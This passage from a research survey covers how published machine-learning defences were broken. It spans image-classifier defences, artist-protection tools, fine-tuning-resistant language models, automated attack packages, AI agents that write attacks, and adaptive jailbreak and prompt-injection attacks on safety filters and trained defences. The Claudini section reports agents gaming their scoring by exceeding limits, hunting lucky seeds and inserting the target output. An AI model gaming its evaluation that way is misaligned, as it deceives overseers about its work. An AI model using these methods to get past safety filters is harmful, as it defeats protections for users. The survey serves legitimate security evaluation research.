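A small step in the remaining direction moves the image towards a wrong label and hardly changes the detector's score. The AUC fell to 0.02, which means the detector nearly always rated an altered image as less suspicious than an ordinary one. Carlini recorded his screen from opening the code to the final break and published the recording, so anyone can check how long it took.

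Shan and colleagues added randomness and extra layers to the defence before their paper came out, and Carlini did not test the new version. Nine months later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked a version with the randomness in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, using a developed form of Carlini's method. They set the detector to reject 5% of ordinary images, and every one of their altered images still passed it and received the wrong label they had chosen. Shan and colleagues had reported a success rate of 2%, and they confirmed that the new images evaded their detector. Bryniarski and colleagues say the method changes a few lines of ordinary PGD, and their attacks on small photographs took a few minutes on one graphics processor. They also used it to beat three other published detectors, so the work of developing it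 was not specific to the honeypot.

### Sabre: four versions of the code and four breaks

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that the best attacks fooled it on 11% of small photographs, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the main computer security conferences, accepted it for its 2024 meeting. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) broke the original code and then each of three revisions, changing one line each time. Carlini also broke AI-Guardian, which S&P had accepted the year before Sabre.

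| Version | Why the designers' attack failed | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | A BPDA wrapper discarded a usable gradient | Removed the wrapper | 0% accuracy |
| First revision | A faulty rounding function reversed the gradient | Added a wrapper | Attack succeeded on 21% of digits and 100% of photographs |
| Late May 2024 | Rounding made the gradient zero | Commented out the rounding during the attack | 0% accuracy on photographs |
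| 4 June 2024 | Following the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Flipped the sign of the step size | 4% accuracy on photographs |

Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the designers' test code wrapped the filter in BPDA, so PGD used a rough approximation of that gradient. Removing the wrapper reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to below 5%, and running PGD for 100 steps instead of 7 reduced it to zero.

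Diallo and Patras accepted this result. They said the first release had been incomplete and added a stage that rounds pixel values, to pure black or white for digits and to one decimal place for photographs. Because they had described Sabre as differentiable throughout, they wrote their own smooth rounding function. A bug made its slope negative almost everywhere, so each PGD step led away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen. He wrapped the faulty function in BPDA, and the attack then succeeded on every photograph. He had to train the photograph model himself because the designers had not supplied one.

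The rounding did give the digits some protection. Most pixels in that dataset are close to black or white, and a change of at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't push them past the halfway point. But a 2017 paper had already reported that an attack succeeded only 13% of the time against black-and-white rounding alone. The attack on Sabre succeeded 21% of the time, so the rest of Sabre was weakening the defence. When Carlini rounded the pixel values to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time.

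The designers replied that the fix was incomplete for photographs and needed a further adjustment. Carlini (2024) recounted in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, that he emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code or a description of the change, and received neither. He then appealed to the conference's programme chairs, but several exchanges with them produced nothing new. He published the first two breaks on 6 May, two weeks before the conference.

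On 24 and 27 May the designers released new code, with about 300 changed lines, and a trained model for photographs. Carlini broke it on 27 May. The new code rounded the inputs of one network to eight levels, which masked the gradient, and the model appeared to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini switched the rounding off while computing the attack and back on for the final test.

The fourth version had no rounding. According to Carlini, the designers said that it matched their original experiments, although they had earlier told him that rounding was a necessary part they had left out by mistake. When he ran their own test on it, accuracy under attack rose to 100%, whereas their paper had reported 93%. Since steps along the gradient were making the model more accurate, he tried reversing them, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% it would get by guessing.

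Carlini printed the designers' reply to his criticisms in full. They said they had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the strongest of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered an attack designed specifically against Sabre to be future work. They had used BPDA to make sure the code was differentiable regardless of implementation. They also said that their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients, so Carlini was wrong to fault them for omitting other kinds. He answered that an attacker who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

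The dispute over the threat model doesn't affect the breaks, because all four used gradient attacks, which even the designers' narrow reading allows. Their definition of an adaptive attack is harder to defend, since their paper called Sabre almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones without defining the term. The reply covers only the criticisms of the original paper, and the history of the later versions comes from Carlini alone. He reports that the designers would not check the altered images he sent them after the fourth break.

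Carlini later recalled in an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, that a defence published at S&P had taken him "an hour or 2" to break early in 2024. He didn't name it, but the description fits Sabre. He was presumably counting only the attack, and perhaps only the first one, since the exchange with the designers began by late March and lasted until June.

### Pictures that resist imitation

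Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth protect artists from people who train an image generator to copy their style. The artist runs a picture through one of these tools before posting it online, which makes small changes meant to spoil the training. Glaze, for example, alters the picture so that the generator encodes it as if it were in a different style. Here the defender makes the adversarial example, and the attacker tries to remove the changes.

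Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that Glaze did worse than its designers had reported, even when nobody tried to get round it. They trained a generator on protected pictures with a standard script and compared its output with that of a generator trained on unprotected ones. People preferred the output of the generator trained on protected pictures in 30% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that the protection made no difference. The designers' figures implied a rate of 10% at most.

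The best attack added random noise to the protected picture and passed it through a public program that enlarges images and removes noise. The typical result was above 40% against all three tools. Glaze's designers had already tested a similar method that compressed the picture before enlarging it, and found that the protection survived. A more complicated method that used the generator's internal workings was no better than the simple one.

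Hönig and colleagues did not record how many hours their attack took. It probably took little effort to develop, since its parts existed before the protection tools did, and most of the visible work went into measuring the result. No formula can reliably tell whether a picture imitates an artist's style, so they paid online workers to judge pairs of images. The study covered three tools, five methods, ten artists and ten subjects, with five workers for each pair and separate questions about style and quality, which comes to 15,000 judgements. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses, and the online workers may have missed differences that artists would notice. The least vulnerable of the ten artists also kept much stronger protection than the typical one.

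Newer versions of Glaze and Mist came out after the user study, and the same attack beat both in a smaller check. Glaze's developers then released version 2.1 to stop the specific methods that Hönig and colleagues had shown them. An update can't protect pictures that are already online, because a forger may have saved the old copies. *Glaze* (2023) had warned that the tool was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it. Carlini says in the same interview, which also ran as Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Special*, that a defender has to commit to a scheme first, and an attacker can then spend six months analysing it.

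### Language models built to resist fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can fine-tune it, or train it further on a small set of examples, which can remove its refusals. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two defences against this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise trains a model so that harmful questions produce something close to random noise inside it. Its designers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) scrambles a model's knowledge of weapons, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the scrambling is hard to undo. Its designers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

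Qi and colleagues started by repeating the designers' attacks. The test code for RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the most successful run at two of the settings left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR's designers had measured success with a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. Of three attacks they had reported, two had failed completely and one had reached about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, each attack's most successful run scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

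They then looked into why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients became enormous in the first few steps, and the oversized updates appeared to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with smaller steps avoided this, and the attack then worked consistently. Fine-tuning on harmless text also restored much of what the two defences had supposedly removed, so the defences had not erased that knowledge.

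Meanwhile, TAR's designers found that they had trained the model on contaminated data and published a corrected version with an explanation. At their request, Qi and colleagues used it for most of their tests. The corrected version fixed one weakness that Qi and colleagues had found in the first, but it gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions and solved only 5% of school maths problems in a test set, compared with 74% for the original model. The designers had reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that TAR's robustness varied against methods that train only a small number of parameters. Qi and colleagues objected that only two of the 28 attacks in the headline average were of this kind, so the average hid the most effective attack.

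The paper does not report how long the work took. Each run against TAR took 1,000 steps on a model with eight billion parameters. Most runs used 64 texts per step, and at that size five repeats of a single setting used 320,000 texts. Carlini advised on the project but did none of the technical work. He said in the interview that the lessons from image attacks carried over but many of the techniques did not, and that the students had to do a lot of work. His host introduced the same episode as a quick defeat of TAR, but neither of them said how long it took.

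Later work suggests that computation can replace much of this labour. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran automatic searches with 40 trials for each of nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had added defences. For every model, at least one attack made it highly compliant with harmful requests while leaving its abilities largely intact. They also cite a review which found that designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

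*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used two low-effort, well-known methods to get past refusals without any fine-tuning. Against TAR, the better method raised the attack success rate from 4% to 62% on one set of requests, but only from 29% to 33% on another. TAR's designers claimed only that it resists fine-tuning, so the result is a useful warning but not, strictly, a break.

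Filtering dangerous material out of the training data from the start may make a model's defences substantially harder to break. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took this approach, and its models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. An attacker would have to teach such a model the missing material instead of uncovering it. These are the designers' own measurements, though, and other designers' step counts have shrunk when outsiders tested them.

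### What made a break quick or slow

| Case | Recorded time | Access to the defence | What it took to test one idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, first version | 2.5 hours | Early copy of the code | 100 steps on a small image classifier |
| Sabre | One or two hours, from memory | Public code, revised three times | Rerunning the designers' test |
| Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth | None | Code for two, a finished program for Glaze | Training an image generator and asking people to judge |
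| RepNoise and TAR | None | Public code and models | Fine-tuning a large language model, several times over |

Familiarity with earlier defences probably saved the most time. Carlini described going through a mental list of defences he had broken until he found the pattern that the new one fitted. Every version of Sabre had a gradient problem, and years earlier he had first used the combined loss that worked on the honeypot. Qi and colleagues had no comparable list for models that resist fine-tuning.

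The time each trial takes also matters, because attackers find their settings by trial and error. Carlini could try weights of 5, 10 and 8 against the honeypot in a single sitting. The same search against TAR would have required a long training run for each value, repeated several times to check that a failure wasn't bad luck.

The work becomes more routine once an attacker has a usable gradient. The main task left is choosing what to optimise, and Carlini recommends the simplest loss available because it is the easiest to debug. Nearly all the work of breaking Sabre was finding out why the gradient was missing or wrong.

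The effect of missing code depended on the attack. Carlini waited six weeks for Sabre's second fix, but the wait added very little to his working time. Hönig and colleagues never got Glaze's code and hardly needed it, because their attack works on the finished pictures. RepNoise and TAR had public code and models, but attacking them still seems to have taken the most work.

### Who keeps the records

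Both reported times come from Carlini, and only the honeypot figure is supported by a recording. He gave each time to show how easy the break had been. Nobody noted the hours for the breaks that seem to have been harder, so an average of the known times would be too low. He also tends to know in advance which defences he can break, since he says those with serious flaws in their evaluations are usually easy.

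Failed attacks are rarer still in print. They would be valuable evidence about development effort, but researchers have little reason to publish them.

Carlini's speed also depends on long practice. By 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defences, and he believes that his papers contain more breaks of image-classifier defences than everyone else's combined. He thinks that hundreds or even thousands of other people could do the same work, but these records contain no times for them. The honeypot case suggests that attackers' ability can vary widely. Shan and colleagues knew their defence better than Carlini did, but the same formula didn't work when they tried it.

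## Attacks made by standard software and by AI agents

Since 2020, researchers have tried to put some of an experienced attacker's skill into software. They began with a fixed package of attacks, then built programs that search for attacks, and now use language models to write them.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many inflated results on the fixed step size and usual loss of ordinary PGD.

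Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole region of allowed changes. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the model gives to the right category. When a model is extremely confident, that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. With $z_i$ for the score of category $i$, $y$ for the true category, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest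 scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the first category is correct, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. It is still −0.5 when all three scores are 1,000 times larger. One published network kept 80% accuracy when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy and 41% when it used a version of the new loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

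- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong categories.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the package with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that involved no randomness, 48 had lower accuracy than their designers had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The typical fall was about four points, but 13 models lost more than ten, and eight of those lost more than 30. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to zero. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, using attacks that averaged over repeated runs. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more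 than ten points in seven.

Using several different attacks mattered because most of them failed badly on at least one model. Against one defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89% accuracy, while the new loss left 0%. No expert had to study these defences to find such errors, so much of the work in the earlier re-tests was routine enough to automate.

### What a fixed package misses

Croce, Hein and others later built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

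Most models on which AutoAttack does well use adversarial training. They classify images in the ordinary way, so an attacker has no unusual component to bypass. It is easy to build a weak defence that defeats AutoAttack by taking a model on which FAB and Square Attack already fail and adding a rounding stage like the one described earlier, which makes both versions of Auto-PGD fail too.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, but said it was not the ultimate attack. After comments from reviewers, *RobustBench* (2020) included a more balanced discussion of standardised and adaptive attacks. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks run by outsiders, and shows each model's lowest known accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack. This gives some protection against designers who, deliberately or not, tune a defence until AutoAttack fails.

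### Searching for an attack that fits the defence

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) counted nine different losses in the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used to break the thirteen defences. But the same kinds of adjustment recurred. An expert changes the attack's settings, removes or approximates an awkward component, or chooses a different loss. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searches through combinations of these adjustments.

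The program first tries to make the model easier to attack. It tests every place where it could substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass (BPDA), and then every layer it could remove. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one combination is left. Next it searches for another attack on the images on which the first one failed, and it finishes with a sequence of three attacks.

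Yao and colleagues compared the resulting attacks with AutoAttack, adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On 10 of 24 defences, the new attacks fooled the model on 3.0% to 50.8% more of the images. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, but the new attacks typically ran twice as fast. The search took 40 minutes to 26 hours per defence on one consumer graphics card. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than a tenth of a point, which suggests that AutoAttack had already measured their robustness well.

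Yao and colleagues also compared their program with handmade attacks on three defences. They had left the key part of each handmade attack out of the program's search.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Under the automatic search (%) | Under the handmade attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that rejects images when its confidence is low | 77.6 | 39.5 with three attacks, 26.9 with eight | 31.6 |
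| The deliberately jagged network from the 2020 study, with adversarial training | 5.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| A detector from the 2020 study | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0 |

The program nearly matched the experts on two defences and, with a longer search, beat the designers' own attack on the third. But its time limit could make a defence look stronger than it was. With a smaller limit on pixel changes, the jagged network kept 64% accuracy when the program discarded any attack that needed more than a few seconds per image. When Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 18%, but the attack took 38 hours to run. They expected people to keep inventing new kinds of attack, a "highly creative process" that they said could not yet be fully automated.

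### GPT-4 writes the code for AI-Guardian

Language models can also automate the programming of an attack. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) broke a defence without writing any of the attack code himself. He described each step in English, and GPT-4 turned it into a program.

AI-Guardian relies on a secret. Before classifying an image, it overwrites certain pixels with a hidden pattern. The designers train the network to answer with shuffled labels when the pattern is present, so that a picture of a 3 might come out as a 7, and the system then reverses the shuffle. The attacker has the network and can query the defended system, but doesn't know which pixels it overwrites, what the pattern is or how the labels are shuffled. Carlini recovered all three:

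1. **The overwritten pixels.** He changed one pixel at a time and looked for those that never affected the output. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 785 queries.
2. **The shuffle.** Training had made it unusually easy to push the network from each label to its shuffled partner. Ten steps of PGD for each pair of labels showed which pairs were easy, with no queries to the defended system.
3. **The pattern.** He used gradient descent to find a pattern that made the public network reproduce the defended system's answers. He could reuse answers from the first step.

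Each step worked perfectly on 100 newly trained models. On the designers' own models, the full attack produced a wrong label of Carlini's choosing 92% of the time, reducing robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%. The designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

GPT-4 wrote each piece of code in under a minute and made few mistakes in routine programming, but it made errors in the complicated parts of the algorithms. It never asked for clarification, and it repeated mistakes that Carlini had already corrected. It also faithfully carried out his bad ideas, such as trying to recover the pattern before he had realised he needed the shuffle first. Carlini had no doubt he could have written the attack faster by hand.

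Someone with ideas but less programming skill might have gained more from using GPT-4. Carlini compared it with the four undergraduates who had worked under his direction on the attack that beat the later honeypot. None of them had attacked a defence before, and he wrote no code for that project either. Unlike GPT-4, the students had to find and read the literature first, but they learned from corrections. An expert supervised both projects, and AI-Guardian was an easy target, which Carlini chose partly because it was "obviously insecure". The AI-Guardian paper had reported that attacks mostly failed even when each pixel could change by twice the full range of brightness, which would let an attacker replace the whole picture.

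### AutoAdvExBench: 75 defences for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to try next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences without an expert telling them how.

They started with 612,495 papers from a preprint server and used a simple classifier, GPT-4o and their own reading to narrow these down to 211 varied defences with public code. They tried to run each one, but most still didn't work after a few hours, usually because the code needed obsolete libraries or lacked instructions. The remaining 46 papers gave 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and other researchers had re-implemented some of them. If each of the 165 failures took three hours, the team spent about 500 hours on code that nobody could attack. Anyone who re-tests old defences has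 to spend time getting code to run, whether a person or an agent writes the attack.

The benchmark also includes 24 textbook-style defences from a self-study course. Carlini and his co-authors on the course rewrote these from published defences to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing these with the benchmark's other defences helps separate the difficulty of the attack from the difficulty of the code.

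For each defence, an agent may receive the paper, the code, a limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, and a program measures the defence's accuracy on them. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the accuracies of all the defences. When they need a single number, they count the successful attacks, meaning those that reduce accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

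This threshold differs from the usual meaning of a break because it ignores what the designers claimed. Some of the 51 are sound, adversarially trained models that should pass the test. One of them, TRADES, has about 85% ordinary accuracy and kept 53% under AutoAttack, so even a very good attack on it would count as a failure. The highest achievable score is therefore below 100%, though nobody has worked out how far below. The team also warns that a success is not a definitive break, because some implementations may be simplified or badly tuned.

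General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences in *AutoAdvExBench*, so Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built an agent that works in four stages. It rewrites the defence as a function from an image to a set of probabilities, gives that function a usable gradient, tries a one-step attack, and finally tries a many-step attack. The results appeared in two versions, and the one from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a newer model and an ensemble of several agents.

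| Version | Attacker | Textbook-style defences beaten | Real defences beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| First | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| ICML | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML | Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Agents were much worse at attacking the real code, and most of their failures came before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote 31 of the 51 real defences as working functions and got a gradient through 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. No model beat any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't contain. Athalye and colleagues had also spent most of their time getting working code.

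Six of the thirteen defences from the 2020 study are in the real set, which allows a direct comparison with human experts. The agents in the first version beat two of the six. Tramèr and colleagues had broken all six, although they counted a smaller fall in accuracy as a break. The agents also beat two of the three versions of Sabre in the set. They made no progress against the honeypot, but the benchmark's copy labelled only 38% of unaltered images correctly, so it may be faulty.

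Published attacks had already broken many of these defences. The models' training data could have included these attacks, but that doesn't seem to have helped much. Even when the team gave an agent the paper describing a successful attack, the agent's success rate hardly improved.

The average cost of attacking a defence ranged from 51 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.74 dollars with OpenAI's o1. At 51 cents an attempt, with six successes in 51 attempts, each successful attack on a real defence cost about four dollars. These figures leave out the work of building the agent and getting the code to run.

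None of these scores comes from a 2026 model. The newest model in Carlini's public log of the agents' attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest in the ICML results is Opus 4. The best single-model score on real defences rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions, both from 2025. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the 37% is best read as a minimum for what current agents could do.

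### Claudini: agents that improve the attack algorithm

In *Claudini* (2026), which appeared at ICML, agents instead tried to improve the general algorithms that researchers use to attack language models. These algorithms search for a suffix, a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output when added to the end of a prompt. They use the model's gradients, so they work directly only on models whose parameters are available.

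The researchers gave each agent a library of 33 published algorithms, with their results and a scoring program. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it on a GPU, studied the score and repeated the process. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks messages against a safety policy. During the search, the agent worked on a single harmful request, with $10^{15}$ operations per run. The researchers then tested its algorithms on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with $3\times10^{17}$ operations per attack. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of the requests past the filter. The best algorithms from two independent 100-attempt runs got 75% and 80% past it.

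The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, without access to the target. Their task was to make these models output strings of random tokens. The best algorithm they produced made Meta-SecAlign follow an injected instruction in all 50 test cases, while the best older algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after automatic tuning. Each attack could use up to $10^{18}$ operations, which would take a little under an hour on a processor running at $3\times10^{14}$ operations a second. Running the attack could therefore still take substantial computation, even though no person had developed it.

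An agent might beat older algorithms just by finding better settings, so the comparison with the tuning program is a useful check. The program tried 100 settings for each of 25 older algorithms. Claude's sixth attempt beat the program's best result, and Claude's final loss was about a tenth as large. The comparison on the safety filter is weaker evidence because it didn't include tuned versions of the older algorithms.

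The agents progressed mostly by combining and adjusting published ideas. Their few new ideas were mainly ways of escaping when the search got stuck. Access to earlier work was essential. Claude reached a loss of 0.12 on the practice task with the full library, and 2.12 with only one basic algorithm and the internet. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03 under the same restriction. Human attackers had already done much of the development work by publishing the library.

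People also had to watch the agents for cheating. Late in one run, Claude exceeded the permitted suffix length and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score but not its results on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut, which was to put the desired output into the starting text. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

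### Can software make adaptive attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded from this that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Later work supports the reason but not the conclusion. No known fixed procedure breaks every weak defence, and AutoAttack's failures show why one would be hard to build. But a program can adapt an attack to a particular defence. Yao and colleagues' automated search chose different components for different defences and came close to handmade attacks it had not been given. By 2025, AI agents were reading a defence's code, working out how to get a gradient through it and writing an attack, with no expert directing them. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also worked on the benchmark that tested this.

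*Claudini* is less direct evidence on this question than its results suggest. The agents designed the attack on Meta-SecAlign without seeing that model, so it was not adaptive. Its success shows that a stronger general attack can make a tailored one unnecessary. The attack on the safety filter was closer to adaptive, but the researchers, rather than the agents, chose the target output, which made the filter skip its reasoning and declare the message safe. That choice depended on knowing how the filter worked and was probably the part of the attack most specific to the defence.

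Software now does most of the long trial and error involved in attacking a defence, at least when the defence resembles earlier ones. Human experts are still needed, mainly to invent new kinds of attack, decide what the attack should aim for, get old code to run and check that a good score is real.

### What cheap attempts change

Automation reduces development effort $D$ to almost nothing for an attacker who doesn't mind which defence they break. Each attempt costs a few dollars, so the attacker can try dozens of targets and use whichever attack works. An attacker who has to beat one particular defence gains less, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason. When Carlini and colleagues asked language models for an attack without letting them run and correct their code, eight attempts at each defence produced no more successes than one. The agents in these studies had the target's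 code and parameters, which the operator of a commercial system normally keeps private.

Designers have more to gain from these tools because they already have working code, a trained model and someone who knows how the parts fit together. They therefore avoid the stage where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 of 51 defences. Running AutoAttack, an automatic search and an agent on a new image defence should take a few days of computing at most, and little of the designers' own time. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks from such agents, and that a claim of robustness isn't credible otherwise.

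Passing such a test is only modest evidence of strength, and how modest depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 40% of those. Among 100 defences, it breaks 28 and fails on 72, of which 42 are breakable and 30 are sound. A defence that survives therefore has a 58% chance of being breakable. If the agent broke 90% of the breakable defences, that chance would fall to 19%. Designers who report that an agent failed therefore need to report how often the same agent succeeds against defences known to be weak.

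## Twelve language-model defences tested by software and by people

By 2020, nearly all the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. Many designers stopped doing this when research moved to language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, these designers now usually replay old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with a small budget, without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how researchers tested image defences a decade earlier.

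They give examples rather than a count, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but two other teams noticed the same gap in 2025. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, knew of no earlier study of adaptive attacks on defences of this kind. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, named several defences whose designers had not tested adaptive attacks. The methods were available by 2024, when *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* used expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging technique from image attacks, against five prompt-injection defences. Its adapted attacks worked better against those defences than the ordinary version did with no defence in place.

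### Why language models are harder to test

An attacker targeting an image classifier uses the gradient to find pixel changes that stay within a fixed limit and produce a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that little of this applies to language models.

- **Defining the problem.** Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply. A prompt can be any text of any length, so there is no natural limit like the one on pixels, and some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model.
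- **Finding attacks.** Text changes in whole tokens, so gradients are a poor guide. The best attacks often come from people, and a designer can't find the worst case just by running a program.
- **Measuring the result.** Another language model usually judges whether a reply is harmful, and the same attack may fool the judge. A defence that used this judge to block replies would get a perfect score by construction. Commercial models also change without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test.

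Rando and colleagues also present two arguments against their view. The field may simply have moved from toy problems to real ones, and newer models do seem harder to attack. They reply that a model can improve against typical attacks and still fail against the best one, and that weak tests can't show whether it would. They want researchers to say whether a paper demonstrates a real vulnerability or studies a narrow problem that can be measured exactly.

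The argument about vague goals is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. If an injection is meant to make an agent send an email, software can check whether the email was sent. Rando and colleagues accept this but point out that realistic test environments are expensive to build. Vague goals therefore can't explain why so many prompt-injection defences had weak tests.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

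Nasr and colleagues took twelve defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. All the methods repeat the same four steps:

1. **Propose** some new attack texts.
2. **Score** them by trying them on the defended system.
3. **Select** the most promising.
4. **Update** whatever produces the next batch.

The gradient version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable and used GCG on only one defence.

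In the reinforcement learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the reply and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. Each test case gets 32 separate sessions, or 160 attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to write attacks like those that scored well. The team used a model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper.

The search version leaves the attacking model unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts and their results and writes improved ones. Another model scores the new attempts from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. Each search makes at most 800 queries. In the fourth version, people do all of this.

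Automatic scores can mislead the attacker. Against one defence, the reinforcement learning model raised its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited a tendency of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Prompts, training, filters and secrets

**Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, bookings and chat messages. A stored attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models. The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's effect because it comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, a model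 already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stored attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so a static test on that model would have shown that Spotlighting did little. RPO, a third defence, adds a passage that a program has tuned to block known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

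**Training on known attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign trained models on examples of attacks. Meta-SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which the search attack raised to 96%. A reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against the other two. Early adversarial training for image models had failed in a similar way when it used a fixed set of attacks. Mądry and colleagues did better by generating new attacks throughout training.

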